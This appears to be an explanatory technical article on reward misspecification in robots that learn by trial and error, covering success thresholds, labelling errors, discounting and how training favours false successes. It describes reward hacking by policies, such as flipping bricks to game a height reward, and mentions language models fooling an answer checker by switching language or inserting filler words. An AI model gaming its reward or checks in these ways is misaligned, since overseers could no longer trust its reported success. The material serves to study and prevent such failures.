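# Reward specification errors from fixed success criteria in robots that learn by trial and error

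## How a learning robot is told that it has succeeded

A robot that learns by trial and error attempts a task thousands of times and gradually favours the actions that have scored well. Often no person watches the attempts, and a few lines of code read the robot's sensors and label each one a success or a failure. The code usually compares one measurement with a fixed number, such as whether the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart or whether the block rose 3 cm. This rule is the *success criterion*, and the number in it is the *threshold*. The *intended task* is what the designer wants done. If an attempt can meet the criterion without completing the intended task, the robot may learn to do that instead.

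The general method is reinforcement learning, in which software improves its behaviour using a numerical score instead of worked examples.

### One grasping robot

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. At every step, the software receives the camera image, the height of the gripper and whether the gripper is open. It then commands the arm to move a given distance, turn by a given angle, open or close the gripper, or stop. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Here, a neural network scores candidate commands, and the arm carries out the best one found. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to the stop command or the 20-step limit. A *rollout* is the record of what the robot sensed and did during an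 episode.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise a number called the *reward*. In QT-Opt, the reward is 1 if the gripper holds an object above a certain height when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. Each step before the last subtracts 0.05, so a grasp completed on the tenth step gives a total of 0.55, and one completed on the twentieth gives 0.05.

There is a second, less visible pressure towards speed. Most algorithms maximise a sum in which later rewards count for less:

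r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Lower values of γ reduce delayed rewards much more. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained two policies on the same recorded grasps, using camera images alone and no penalty per step. The policy grasped successfully 53% of the time with γ at 0.9, but only 28% with γ at 0.7. A likely reason is that a successful grasp ten steps away counts as 0.35 when γ is 0.9 and only 0.03 when it is 0.7. Keeping γ at 0.9 and adding the 0.05 penalty per step raised the success rate to 63%, with the same success criterion in all three runs.

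After further training, the full system succeeded in 96% of its grasp attempts on new test objects. It also did things nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip on it. The reward specified the outcome but not how to reach it. This freedom is much of the method's appeal, but it also makes errors in the reward matter, because a policy is equally free to find unexpected ways to reach the wrong outcome.

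### Why the label has to be automatic

The QT-Opt team used more than 580,000 grasp attempts, collected over about 800 robot hours. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends. Levine, Pastor and colleagues had earlier gathered over 800,000 attempts in two months, with between 6 and 14 arms running at a time (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, 2016). If a person needed ten seconds to judge each of these attempts, the judging would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

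People can mark good grasps on photographs beforehand, but Pinto and Gupta (2015) point out two problems with this in *Supersizing Self-supervision*. Most objects can be held in many ways, so a complete set of marks is hard to produce, and people's ideas of what an object is bias where they place the marks. Their robot instead made 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 hours. In this kind of *self-supervised* learning, the robot's own sensors and code supply the labels, so no person has to judge each attempt.

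Labelling success is easy in a simulator because the program already holds the exact position of every object, but a physical robot has no such record. In *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) list the missing reward function among the three main obstacles to learning outside an instrumented laboratory, where the robot has to work out its reward from what it can sense. They trained a three-fingered hand overnight with nobody involved, so nobody would have been there to notice a bad label.

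In Levine and colleagues' system, the robot labels each attempt a success or failure once, at the final step, and applies that label to the training sample from every step. A wrong label at the end of a ten-step grasp therefore adds ten mislabeled samples to the data.

### Five choices in one short rule

One possible rule for success is "the block is 3 cm above the table". Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used a version of this rule in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, where a simulated arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They reasoned that a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. The rule leaves five things for a programmer to settle before it will run.

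Code that checks whether a robot has lifted a block must read the height of a particular point on the block, and the choice of point changes how far the robot has to lift it. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for the SAPIEN simulator, uses a cube 4 cm on a side and reads the position of its centre. The centre starts 2 cm above the table, so the tutorial sets its threshold at 4 cm to require a 2 cm lift. Applied to the same cube, the 3 cm rule would require a 3 cm lift if the code measured the bottom face, but only 1 cm if it measured the centre. With the centre as the measured point, a cube tipped onto one corner would pass without leaving the table, because its centre would be about 3.5 cm up. If the code measured the top face, the rule would require no lift, because that face starts at 4 cm.

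A low threshold for a successful lift counts nudges, tilts and sensor noise as successes, while a high one rejects real lifts that stop short of it. The right threshold also depends on where the object and target start. In Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a widely used simulated benchmark, a block counts as delivered when it is within 5 cm of a target. The program places the block and target at random in the same small area, and the target may lie on the tabletop, so some episodes can begin with the criterion already met.

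Systems differ in when they check for success. SAPIEN's code checks the cube's height at every control step, so a cube that the arm has knocked into the air passes if it is above the required height at any check. QT-Opt checks only at the end of the episode, so the robot gets no reward for a block that it lifts and then drops.

Popov and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success, while SAPIEN's example gives a bonus of 100 on top of smaller rewards for bringing the hand near the cube and raising it. Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter. The smaller rewards in SAPIEN's example add up to at most 2 per step, and they are near their highest when the cube is just below the height that counts as success. Ignoring discounting, a policy would have to hold the cube there for about fifty steps to match the bonus. If the bonus were 10, it would need only about five steps, and hovering could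 become the better strategy.

Systems differ in whether a success ends the episode. It does in SAPIEN, but the Farama benchmark always runs for 50 steps. In the lifting task that Isaac Sim's *RL Tasks* describes, a success ends the episode during evaluation but not during training. This choice affects how much more a robot earns for a lasting success than for a brief one. Popov and colleagues ran episodes of 150 steps, and their good stacking policies collected totals above 100, so the reward evidently continued for as long as the bricks stayed stacked. If a lifting task of the same length gave a reward of 1 for each step the brick spent above a set height, picking it up at step 50 and holding it there to the end would earn about 100, while tossing it above that height for three steps would earn 3. If the episode ended as soon as the brick passed that height, both would earn the same reward.

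So "the block is 3 cm above the table" describes a family of criteria, and some members of the family reward throwing.

### The criterion beside the task

Suppose the robot is meant to pick up the block and hold it, and the code checks at every step whether the block's bottom face is more than 3 cm above the table. An attempt then has four possible outcomes.

| | The robot does the intended task | The robot does not do the intended task |
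|---|---|---|
| **Criterion met** | True positive: the gripper holds the block 5 cm up | False positive: the arm knocks the block upwards, and it passes 3 cm and falls |
| **Criterion not met** | False negative: the gripper holds the block firmly at 2.5 cm | True negative: the block never leaves the table |

A *false positive* is an attempt that fails the intended task but is labeled a success. A *false negative* is an attempt that achieves the task but is labeled a failure.

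Early in training, real successes are so rare that even a low rate of false positives does a lot of damage. *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping (2019)* puts the success rate of random grasps at 3%. At that rate, 1,000 random attempts would produce 30 real grasps and 970 failures. A criterion that recognises every real grasp but also passes 3% of the failures would add 29 false successes to the 30 real ones. It would classify about 97% of attempts correctly, but about half of the successes reported to the robot would be false.

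The two errors also affect learning differently. False negatives slow learning or push the policy towards a needlessly strict version of the task, because good behaviour goes unrewarded. False positives reward bad behaviour, which training then makes more common. If knocking the block upwards is easier than gripping it, the share of false positives can rise well above what the designer measured in the first thousand attempts.

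### A wrong reward, an exploited reward and a failure to learn

A trained robot can fail to do its job in three situations, and each needs a different fix. People tend to call any such failure "reward hacking", but the term covers only one of the three.

*Reward misspecification* is a fault in the reward itself that exists before training starts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey mainly about language models, defines it as a reward's failure to rank outcomes in the order the designer would, and this definition also applies to robots. A rule that gives a tossed block the same score as a held one is misspecified even if no robot ever tosses a block.

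*Reward hacking* is behaviour in which a policy earns reward through the mismatch between the reward and the intended task, without doing the task. (Some writers call this "specification gaming", and Murphy's textbook uses "reward hacking" loosely enough to include the faulty reward itself.) *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a stand-in reward as *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a robot can learn nothing from a constant reward. For practical purposes, then, any imperfect criterion can be hacked by some policy. The theorem does not establish whether a particular robot will learn such a policy.

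Whether a flawed success criterion causes errors depends partly on how good the learner is. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a weaker one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. They blame the specification, not the algorithm. A criterion may therefore have a good record only because the learner was mediocre, and a better algorithm can expose a fault that was already there.

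*Failure to learn* is a different problem, since it can happen even when the reward is correct. It is most common with a *sparse reward*, which is given only when the success criterion is met. A policy that never succeeds by chance receives zero for everything it tries, so it has no signal to learn from. The usual remedy is a *shaped reward*, which also rewards partial progress, though each added term can itself be specified wrongly. The lifting task in robosuite, a library of simulated robot tasks, offers both types. The sparse version gives 2.25 for a lifted cube, while the shaped version splits the same total into up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it.

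Comparing the total reward with whether the robot did the task distinguishes most cases. High reward with the task not done suggests reward hacking. Low reward with the task not done usually means the policy has not learned, while low reward with the task done means the criterion is producing false negatives. Misspecification may go unnoticed if the policy has learned the intended behaviour anyway.

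Popov and colleagues encountered misspecification, reward hacking and failure to learn in one simulated project. One of their shaped rewards was misspecified because it measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the policy hacked it by flipping the brick over. The failure to learn came with a sparse reward given only for a finished stack. The criterion was correct, but when episodes started with both bricks on the table, the policy made no progress because it never came close enough to a finished stack to receive the reward. The researchers kept that reward but started episodes at points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, and shortened them from 150 steps to 50. In every training run, the policy then learned to stack within a million steps, the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots.

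## Choosing the measurement, the threshold and the moment of checking

Few robots have a sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding an object, so designers measure something that usually goes with a grasp, such as force on the fingers or a change in the camera's view of the bin. Several teams that trained physical robots between 2015 and 2020 published their rules for judging a grasp, and some also described the grasps their rules misjudged.

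### Force on the fingers

Pinto and Gupta used force to determine whether a grasp had succeeded. Their robot closed its two fingers at a random spot and angle, raised them 20 cm and then read the gripper's force sensor. About 8% of these random attempts succeeded. The lift matters because the sensor would also register a force at table height if the fingers closed on an object too heavy to lift. A force reading 20 cm up means that the fingers have lifted something.

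Thin objects did not cause labelling errors, because this gripper stops closing at 37 mm. It could not hold anything much thinner, so the robot correctly recorded those attempts as failures. The same rule on a gripper that closes fully would need a new test with thin objects.

The rule did not account for how firmly the fingers held the object. In their tests, Pinto and Gupta saw objects slip out of grasps that had looked successful. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) wrote that the force label often counted unstable grasps as successful, and they added a harder test. After each grasp that passed, a second neural network, rewarded for making the object fall, chose one of 15 ways to shake the hand. In a later round, the robot's other arm tried to pull the object away.

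Shaking dislodged about 500 of some 2,400 held objects, so roughly one in five grasps that the old rule counted as successes failed the new test. Fewer objects would probably have fallen in normal use, because the researchers had cut the gripping force from 35 newtons to 7 to make them easier to shake loose. At full gripping force, the policy trained against both shaking and snatching succeeded in 82 of 100 attempts to pick up ten new objects. A policy trained without either, on slightly more data, succeeded in 68. The stricter label probably explains part of the gain, but the shaking also changed which grasps the robot practised later, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Success with one object, a hand tool, however, fell from ten out of ten to six.

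Training with a weaker grip can also expose poor grasps, without any shaking. The robot in *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* also used a force reading as its label, but it squeezed less hard during training than it would in use. This made the task harder without changing the success criterion, because an object held far from its centre of mass tends to twist out of a weak grip. The researchers report results similar to those from shaking, with faster training and less wear on the robot, but they give no side-by-side figures.

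### The gap between the fingers

Levine and colleagues began with a simpler test, which counted a grasp as successful if the closed fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, because something was presumably between them. The gripper already reports its own position, so this test needs no extra hardware and almost no extra time. It worked well for large objects but often missed thin ones. A thin pad of sticky notes fails the test however firmly the fingers hold it. Because the test mislabels the same objects every time, a policy trained on the labels could learn to leave thin objects in the bin.

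The gap between the fingers also doesn't show where on the object they have closed. This matters in *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019), where the robot throws objects into boxes beyond its reach. A screwdriver gripped near its tip swings forward during the throw and leaves the hand much faster than one gripped near its centre of mass, though both grips may leave the same gap.

Their system therefore uses the gap only to decide whether the arm should go on to throw. It labels the grasp later, from where the object lands, and counts it as a success only if the throw was accurate. If an empty gripper passes the gap test, the robot wastes only a few seconds, because nothing lands in the box and the attempt still gets the right label. But if a thin object fails the test, the robot never throws it and a good grasp earns no reward. A test that only decides whether to continue can therefore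 use a lower threshold than one that supplies the final label.

The later check, however, counts some sound grasps as failures because the throws that follow are badly judged, at least until the throwing improves. These labels are false negatives if the intended task is to pick things up, but they are close to what the designer wants if the task is to throw them accurately.

### A difference between two images

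To catch the thin objects that the gap test missed, Levine and colleagues added a *drop test*. The robot moves its arm out of the camera's view, photographs the bin, opens the gripper over it, and takes a second photograph. If the gripper was empty, the two images are usually identical; if it held an object, that object appears in the second image. The test depends on the area the object covers in the image, not on its thickness. They describe the drop test as a supplement to the gap test, so a grasp evidently counted if either test detected an object.

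Kalashnikov and colleagues used the image comparison for QT-Opt and labeled a grasp a success when the difference passed a threshold. They reviewed 28 failures by their best policy and found that 3 were actually successes, probably because a small object changes too few pixels to pass the threshold. In the main test, seven robots made 102 attempts each, or 714 in all. If the 28 failures came from that test, as the 96% success rate suggests, correcting the three labels would raise the rate from 96.1% to 96.5%.

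The researchers took this as a sign that training can tolerate a little noise in the reward. But they report checking only the failures, which can reveal only false negatives. To find false positives, they would have had to check the roughly 686 attempts labeled as successes, where an object that toppled or a change in the light between the two photographs might have been mistaken for a grasp. If only 2% of those labels were wrong, there would be about 14 false positives, compared with the 3 false negatives.

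A difference between images can also serve as a reward for actions other than grasping. In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to push tightly packed blocks apart so that its fingers could fit between them. A successful grasp, which the code detected from the gap between the fingers, earned 1. A push earned 0.5 if it changed the scene enough. To measure the change, the code added up the differences between two height maps of everything on the table, made with a depth camera before and after the push.

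This sum shows that something moved, but not whether the blocks have become easier to grasp. A push that jams two blocks together can earn the same 0.5 as one that separates them. The researchers knew this and relied on the reward for later grasps to teach the robot which pushes were useful. Their criterion measured a precondition of the intended result, since a push must move something to help.

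### Height and touch

A robot that knows where the object is can use its height directly. Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, trained a physical arm to lift a block using a reward that depended on the block's lowest point:

- below 0.5 cm, the reward is 0
- from 0.5 cm to 7.5 cm, it is the height in centimetres divided by 7.5
- above 7.5 cm, it is 1.5

The code measures the block's lowest point, so tilting the block earns no reward. The dead zone below 0.5 cm presumably keeps small errors in the estimated position from earning a reward. The arm learned to lift the block in about ten hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 test trials.

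The rule requires a usable estimate of the block's position throughout the attempt, and it does not check what the hand is doing. In simulation, the same project's code could also read the force on each finger and list which objects were touching. A block counted as stacked only if it touched another object but not the ground or the robot, so the robot had to let go to earn the reward. The physical arm had no touch sensors, so the researchers had to change their rewards.

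When Riedmiller and colleagues rewarded the physical robot for bringing the block to a target location, it learned to carry the block, drag it, and push it with one finger. They counted this as a success because the task was to move the block. If a designer wanted the robot to pick the block up, dragging or pushing it to the target would be a false positive.

Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, wanted to avoid tracking objects, which takes calibrated cameras and software that can fail. Their lifting rule gives a reward of 1 when the touch sensor is on and the gripper is 15 cm above the table. The robot can calculate the gripper's position from its joint angles, so nothing has to locate the block. But because the rule never measures the block, an empty gripper could earn the reward if the sensor responded to the two fingers pressing against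 each other. The researchers report no such problem, and the robot lifted the block reliably after about 9,000 episodes, or six days of training.

In another task from the same project, the arm swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Here the researchers instead used a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with fixed external cameras, to detect whether the robot had caught the ball. The policy received only ordinary camera images and readings from the arm. A label can therefore come from equipment that the finished robot will not have, as long as training takes place where that equipment is installed.

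### Where to put the threshold

All measurements contain errors, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of wrong label but increases the other. Suppose the error in a gripper's finger-gap reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 mm, so that about two-thirds of readings fall within 3 mm of the true gap. In 8,000 of the robot's 10,000 attempts, the fingers close on nothing, and in the other 2,000 they hold an object 8 mm thick.

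| Threshold | Empty closures accepted | Real grasps accepted | Share of labeled successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 3 of 8,000 | 505 of 2,000 (25%) | under 1% |
| 7 mm | 79 of 8,000 | 1,261 of 2,000 (63%) | 6% |
| 5 mm | 382 of 8,000 | 1,683 of 2,000 (84%) | 19% |

With a 10 mm threshold, almost every labeled success is real. This threshold also tolerates some sensor error. If a calibration error added 2 mm to every reading, the 10 mm threshold would accept about 31 empty closures and the 5 mm threshold about 1,270. If every object in the bin were at least 2 cm thick, the 10 mm threshold would still accept more than 99.9% of real grasps.

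When some objects are thin, the 5 mm threshold yields more than three times as many real successes from the same 10,000 attempts. Its false positives do fairly little harm as long as they are random. An empty closure earns the reward about 5% of the time and a real grasp 84% of the time, so the robot still earns much more reward by grasping.

A designer who can put a price on each kind of error can calculate the best threshold. With errors of this kind it is

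t = d/2 + (σ²/d) × ln[(c₊/c₋) × (1 − p)/p]

Here d is the thickness of the object, σ is the standard deviation of the reading, and p is the share of attempts in which the robot actually holds the object. c₊ and c₋ are the harm done by a false positive and a false negative. The first term puts the threshold halfway between the average readings for an empty gripper and a full one. The second term raises it when false positives are very harmful or real grasps are rare.

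In the example, the threshold is 5.6 mm if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. A 5 mm threshold suits a designer who thinks a false positive is about 0.6 times as bad as a false negative. A 10 mm threshold makes sense only if a false positive is about 50 times as bad, or if the designer does not mind losing the thin objects.

False positives are arguably the worse error. *Improving Data Efficiency* points out that a bin usually offers many good grasps, so overlooking one does little harm, while a wrong prediction of success makes the arm attempt a grasp that fails. The paper is weighting errors in its neural network's predictions, not errors in the sensor, but a false success label also pushes the network towards predicting success for grasps that fail.

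The best threshold also falls as the robot improves. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, it is 7.9 mm when 3% of attempts succeed and 3.0 mm when 70% do. Levine and colleagues' robots reached about a 70% success rate by the end of data collection. A threshold strict enough for the first day of training will therefore reject many good grasps later. Lowering it as the success rate rises would be reasonable, provided the policy has not learned to hold its fingers apart without an object.

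Improving the reading is often better than adjusting the threshold. The average of nine independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 mm instead of 3 mm. A 5 mm threshold would then accept 99.9% of the real grasps and fewer than one in a million empty closures. But averaging does not remove an error that all nine readings share. The fingers on Levine and colleagues' grippers wore down unevenly over several months, so a threshold that suited every robot at the start may not have suited them all at the end.

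### When to check, and when to stop

Checking a criterion repeatedly makes it more likely that noise will produce a false pass. In the finger-gap example, a single reading of an empty gripper passes the 5 mm threshold about 5% of the time. If the code takes 20 independent readings during an episode and needs only one to pass, 62% of empty closures will pass. With the 10 mm threshold, under 1% will pass even with 20 readings.

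Requiring several readings in a row solves most of this. If three consecutive readings have to pass the 5 mm threshold, only about 0.2% of empty closures pass the check, while an 8 mm object that stays in the fingers for all 20 readings will almost always pass. Hertweck and colleagues used this kind of rule as a safety limit. Their code ended the episode with no reward if the force at the wrist exceeded 20 newtons for more than three steps in a row, or about a fifth of a second, so a brief spike in the sensor did not end an episode.

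Checking only at the end avoids the repeated chances, but "the end" can mean different moments. In QT-Opt, the policy decides when to stop, and the arm then rises further before the drop test. Many of the failures in one test involved a soft toy octopus. The robot lifted it by a tentacle and ended the episode, and the toy then slipped out as the arm rose. The failure label was correct because the grip was too weak, but the same grasp would have passed if the check had come when the policy stopped. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest requiring a greater height before the episode can end, so that a weak grip fails while the policy can still detect this and respond.

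The researchers also compared this arrangement with a fixed rule that ended the episode when the gripper was closed, was more than 13 cm up and had a command to go higher. They describe the rule as detecting a held object, but the code they print checks only whether the gripper is closed, which can also be true when it is empty. This did not corrupt the labels, which came from the images, but it could end an episode before the robot could try again. When both versions trained on recorded grasps alone, the policy that chose its own stopping point succeeded 87% of the time and the one with the fixed rule 81%. After further practice on the robots, the figures were 96% and 95%, a difference small enough to be chance in tests of about 700 grasps.

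The remaining option is to check at every step and let the episode continue after a success. Riedmiller and colleagues did this in simulated episodes that always lasted 360 steps, or 18 seconds. Their lifting reward gives the robot 1.5 per step when the block is just above 7.5 cm and about 1 when it is just below. The robot therefore never gains more by holding the block just under the threshold than just over it, as it can when a success ends the episode.

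This arrangement needs a measurement that the robot can take while still holding the object, such as force, touch, finger gap or tracked position. The drop test is unsuitable because the robot has to release the object to check whether it had grasped it.

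## Predicting what a criterion will teach

Once a designer has settled on a measurement, a threshold and a moment to check, arithmetic can show much of what the robot will learn before it makes a single attempt. In the simplest case the reward is

r = 1 if m > c, otherwise r = 0

where m is the measurement and c is the threshold. A policy's average reward is then the probability that m exceeds c. Training raises that probability, and anything about an attempt that does not affect it earns nothing.

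### Just over the threshold

If c is 3 cm, the robot gets the same reward for raising a block 3.1 cm or 12 cm, and for gripping it by one corner or across the middle. Despite this *threshold indifference*, the robot has reason to aim higher than 3 cm, because its arm is imprecise and would fall short half the time if it aimed at exactly 3 cm. Suppose the height it reaches varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Aiming at 4 cm gives a 98% chance of passing, and aiming at 5 cm adds only two percentage points. If each extra centimetre takes one more step, and each step carries a penalty of 0.05, as in QT-Opt, the target that maximizes expected reward is about 4.2 cm.

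So the robot learns to leave some margin, but its size depends on the arm's imprecision and how much reward the robot loses by taking longer. The calculation doesn't account for whether the block will later have to clear a 6 cm wall. If the arm improved until its lift height varied by only 1 mm, it would get the most reward by aiming at 3.3 cm, so a more skilful policy may lift the block less.

### When the criterion and the task disagree

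Threshold indifference harms performance when the easiest way to pass the criterion is a poor way to do the task. Suppose a robot has to carry objects across a room, and the criterion checks only that it has lifted them. With a loose grip, the robot lifts every object, but only 30% arrive. A firm grip is harder to achieve and lifts only half the objects, but 90% of those arrive, or 45% of the total. Training on the criterion favours the loose grip because it scores 1, while the firm grip scores 0.5.

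Skalse and colleagues define this kind of reversal formally. Let C(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the criterion, and T(π) the total it can expect under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

C(π) > C(π′) and T(π) < T(π′)

One of the paper's examples resembles a success threshold. The true reward is a smooth bell curve over the robot's position, and the proxy is a step function that gives the same reward everywhere inside a band. A policy that stays just inside the edge of the band always gets the proxy reward. A policy that ends up at the peak half the time and outside the band the other half gets less proxy reward than the first policy but more true reward.

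Considering only good policies does not prevent hacking. The same paper proves that two rewards remain hackable even among policies that score within a small margin of the best, unless both rewards rank those policies identically or one ranks them all equally. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable stand-in reward always exists, but a neural network can represent far too many policies to list.

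The definition is also very strict. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. This includes harmless reversals, in which a policy scores badly under the criterion but is in fact excellent. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Their proofs also assume a finite number of situations and actions, whereas a robot arm moves continuously. To judge whether a policy will exploit a hackable reward, a designer has to know which behaviours that meet the criterion are quick, common at the start of training, and repeatable by the policy.

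### The advantage of a fast false success

Discounting makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a false success after 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, and a real success after 60 steps is worth 0.55. A robot that can do either reliably will earn more from the false one.

The false route can win even if it often fails. If it works with probability p_F after T_F steps, and the real route works with probability p_R after T_R steps, the false route earns more whenever

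p_F / p_R > γ^(T_R − T_F)

Here the right-hand side is 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, so a robot that completes the task 95% of the time would earn more reward from a trick that works 65% of the time. The trick would have to work at least 96% as often as the intended method if γ were 0.999, but only 1.5% as often if γ were 0.9.

The discount applies per step, so its effect depends on the control rate. If an engineer doubles the control rate and leaves γ at 0.99, the real route takes 80 more steps than the false one instead of 40. The false route then has the higher expected return even if it works only 45% as often as the real one.

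In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit discounting with making their policies fast on physical robots. Across tasks such as pushing a memory card into its slot, the policies took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies that imitated people. The two kinds of policy differed in more than the discount, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Speed was desirable in these tasks because the robots earned the reward only by finishing the task.

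With a sound criterion, the pressure towards speed may affect how quickly the robot learns more than what it learns. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.7 hurt QT-Opt's training on recorded grasps, but in a simulator Kalashnikov and colleagues found that the gap mostly closed with practice. The success rates for the two values were 68% and 50% after 300,000 training steps, and 92% and 90% after a million. If there is a false shortcut, the discount also affects which behaviour the robot ends up with.

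*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes software agents taking such shortcuts in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model compared each agent's play with written instructions and rewarded similarity, even when the agent had only partly carried out an instruction. The agents settled on the easiest movements that earned a reward, such as heading in the right direction, and neglected the harder, carefully timed ones.

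### Errors that add up over an episode

As in the finger-gap example, every extra check is another chance for a false pass. If the code ends the episode at the first pass, and each camera frame of a failed attempt has a 1% chance of passing by mistake, the chance of a false pass within 100 independent frames is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

These errors reward doing nothing. Under a perfect criterion, an arm that stays still for 100 frames earns nothing, and one that completes the task at frame 60 earns 0.55 after discounting. With a 1% chance of a false pass in each frame, the idle arm earns 0.43 on average. The working arm earns 0.65, because it too may get a false pass before it finishes. The gap between the two falls from 0.55 to 0.22, and the robot has to detect that smaller gap among much noisier scores.

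The errors are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames share the same lighting, camera angle and arm position. An error in one frame tends to continue into the next, so the robot has fewer separate chances of an error and 63% is an overestimate. But an error that persists usually has a consistent cause, such as a reflection that appears whenever the gripper tilts a certain way, and a policy can learn to recreate that cause.

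### What false negatives teach

A sensor that misses thin objects can teach a robot to leave them in the bin, even if the robot is good at picking them up. Suppose a bin holds thin cards and thick blocks. The robot can grip a card 80% of the time, but the sensor detects only a quarter of those grasps, so trying for a card earns an average reward of 0.20. The robot can grip a block only 50% of the time, but the sensor detects every one of those grasps, so trying for a block earns 0.50. The robot will therefore learn to go for the blocks.

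With only cards left, the robot would still learn to pick them up, because 0.20 is more than zero. It would learn nothing about cards only if the sensor never recognised them.

As the robot attempts more blocks and fewer cards, the measured rate of false negatives falls, even though the sensor has not improved. When cards make up half of the robot's real grasps, the sensor misses 37.5% of those grasps. When cards make up a tenth, it misses 7.5%.

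QT-Opt's image test sometimes missed small objects. Kalashnikov and colleagues report that their robots, when emptying a bin of 28 objects, tended to take the large ones first and the small ones last. These misses would encourage that order, but large objects are also easier to see and grip, so the misses may have had little to do with it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with language models. They trained the models on arithmetic problems, using a program that checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, much like a robot's success criterion. In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first this excluded nearly all correct answers, but the models soon began producing correct answers that it accepted. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made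 the language-detection software misclassify its text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct checker.

### How training reweights outcomes

Many training methods penalise a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. A short formula predicts how common each outcome will become under these methods.

Let p₀(o) be the share of attempts that end in outcome o before training, and p(o) the share afterwards. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

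Σ p(o) r(o) − β Σ p(o) ln[p(o)/p₀(o)]

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. At the best p, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the total. This requires r(o) − β ln[p(o)/p₀(o)] to have the same value for every outcome. Solving for p(o) gives

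p*(o) ∝ p₀(o) · exp(r(o)/β)

where the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that before training, 10% of attempts are real successes, 5% are false successes and 85% are failures. Both kinds of success receive a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the share of each kind of success by e², about 7.4, and leaves the failures at 85. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares are about 38%, 19% and 43%. The measured success rate rises from 15% to 57%, so the robot appears to the designer to be learning well. But false successes have nearly quadrupled, and one in three labeled successes is still false. More training cannot improve that ratio, because both kinds of success receive the same reward.

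If false successes are also faster, the ratio shifts further in their favor. The table compares equal rewards with the discounted rewards from the earlier example, 0.55 for a real success after 60 steps and 0.82 for a false one after 20. A lower β allows training to move the policy further.

| | Real successes | False successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Equal rewards, β = 0.5 | 38% | 19% | 43% |
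| Equal rewards, β = 0.1 | 67% | 33% | under 1% |
| Discounted rewards, β = 0.5 | 21% | 18% | 60% |
| Discounted rewards, β = 0.2 | 29% | 56% | 16% |
| Discounted rewards, β = 0.1 | 12% | 88% | under 1% |

With discounted rewards, real successes become more common and then less common as β falls, while the measured success rate keeps rising. A designer who checked the robot's real performance early in training could see it improve and conclude that the criterion was sound.

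The formula also implies that an outcome becomes more common if its exp(r/β) is above the average over the starting attempts. When β is large, this means that its reward is above the average reward of those attempts. In the example that average is only 0.15, because most attempts fail, so false successes can easily become more common even if they score lower than real ones. If real successes earned 1 and false ones only 0.6, with β at 0.5, false successes would still grow from 5% to about 9%.

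More exactly, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it competes with, meaning those it can replace. A false success that could replace any attempt competes mostly with failures. But if the robot always stacks one of two blocks, and only one is right, stacking the wrong one competes with doing the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that this rule gave the correct prediction in all nine of their training studies, though they caution that retraining a whole network also creates behaviour that the formula cannot predict.

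Many robots learn without this penalty, and a similar rule seems to apply to them. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised version of a method for training language models. In this version, outcomes that earn more than average become more common and the rest become rarer. An outcome that never occurs at the start can never become more common, because training has nothing to reinforce, but a robot that tries random movements may still produce it by chance.

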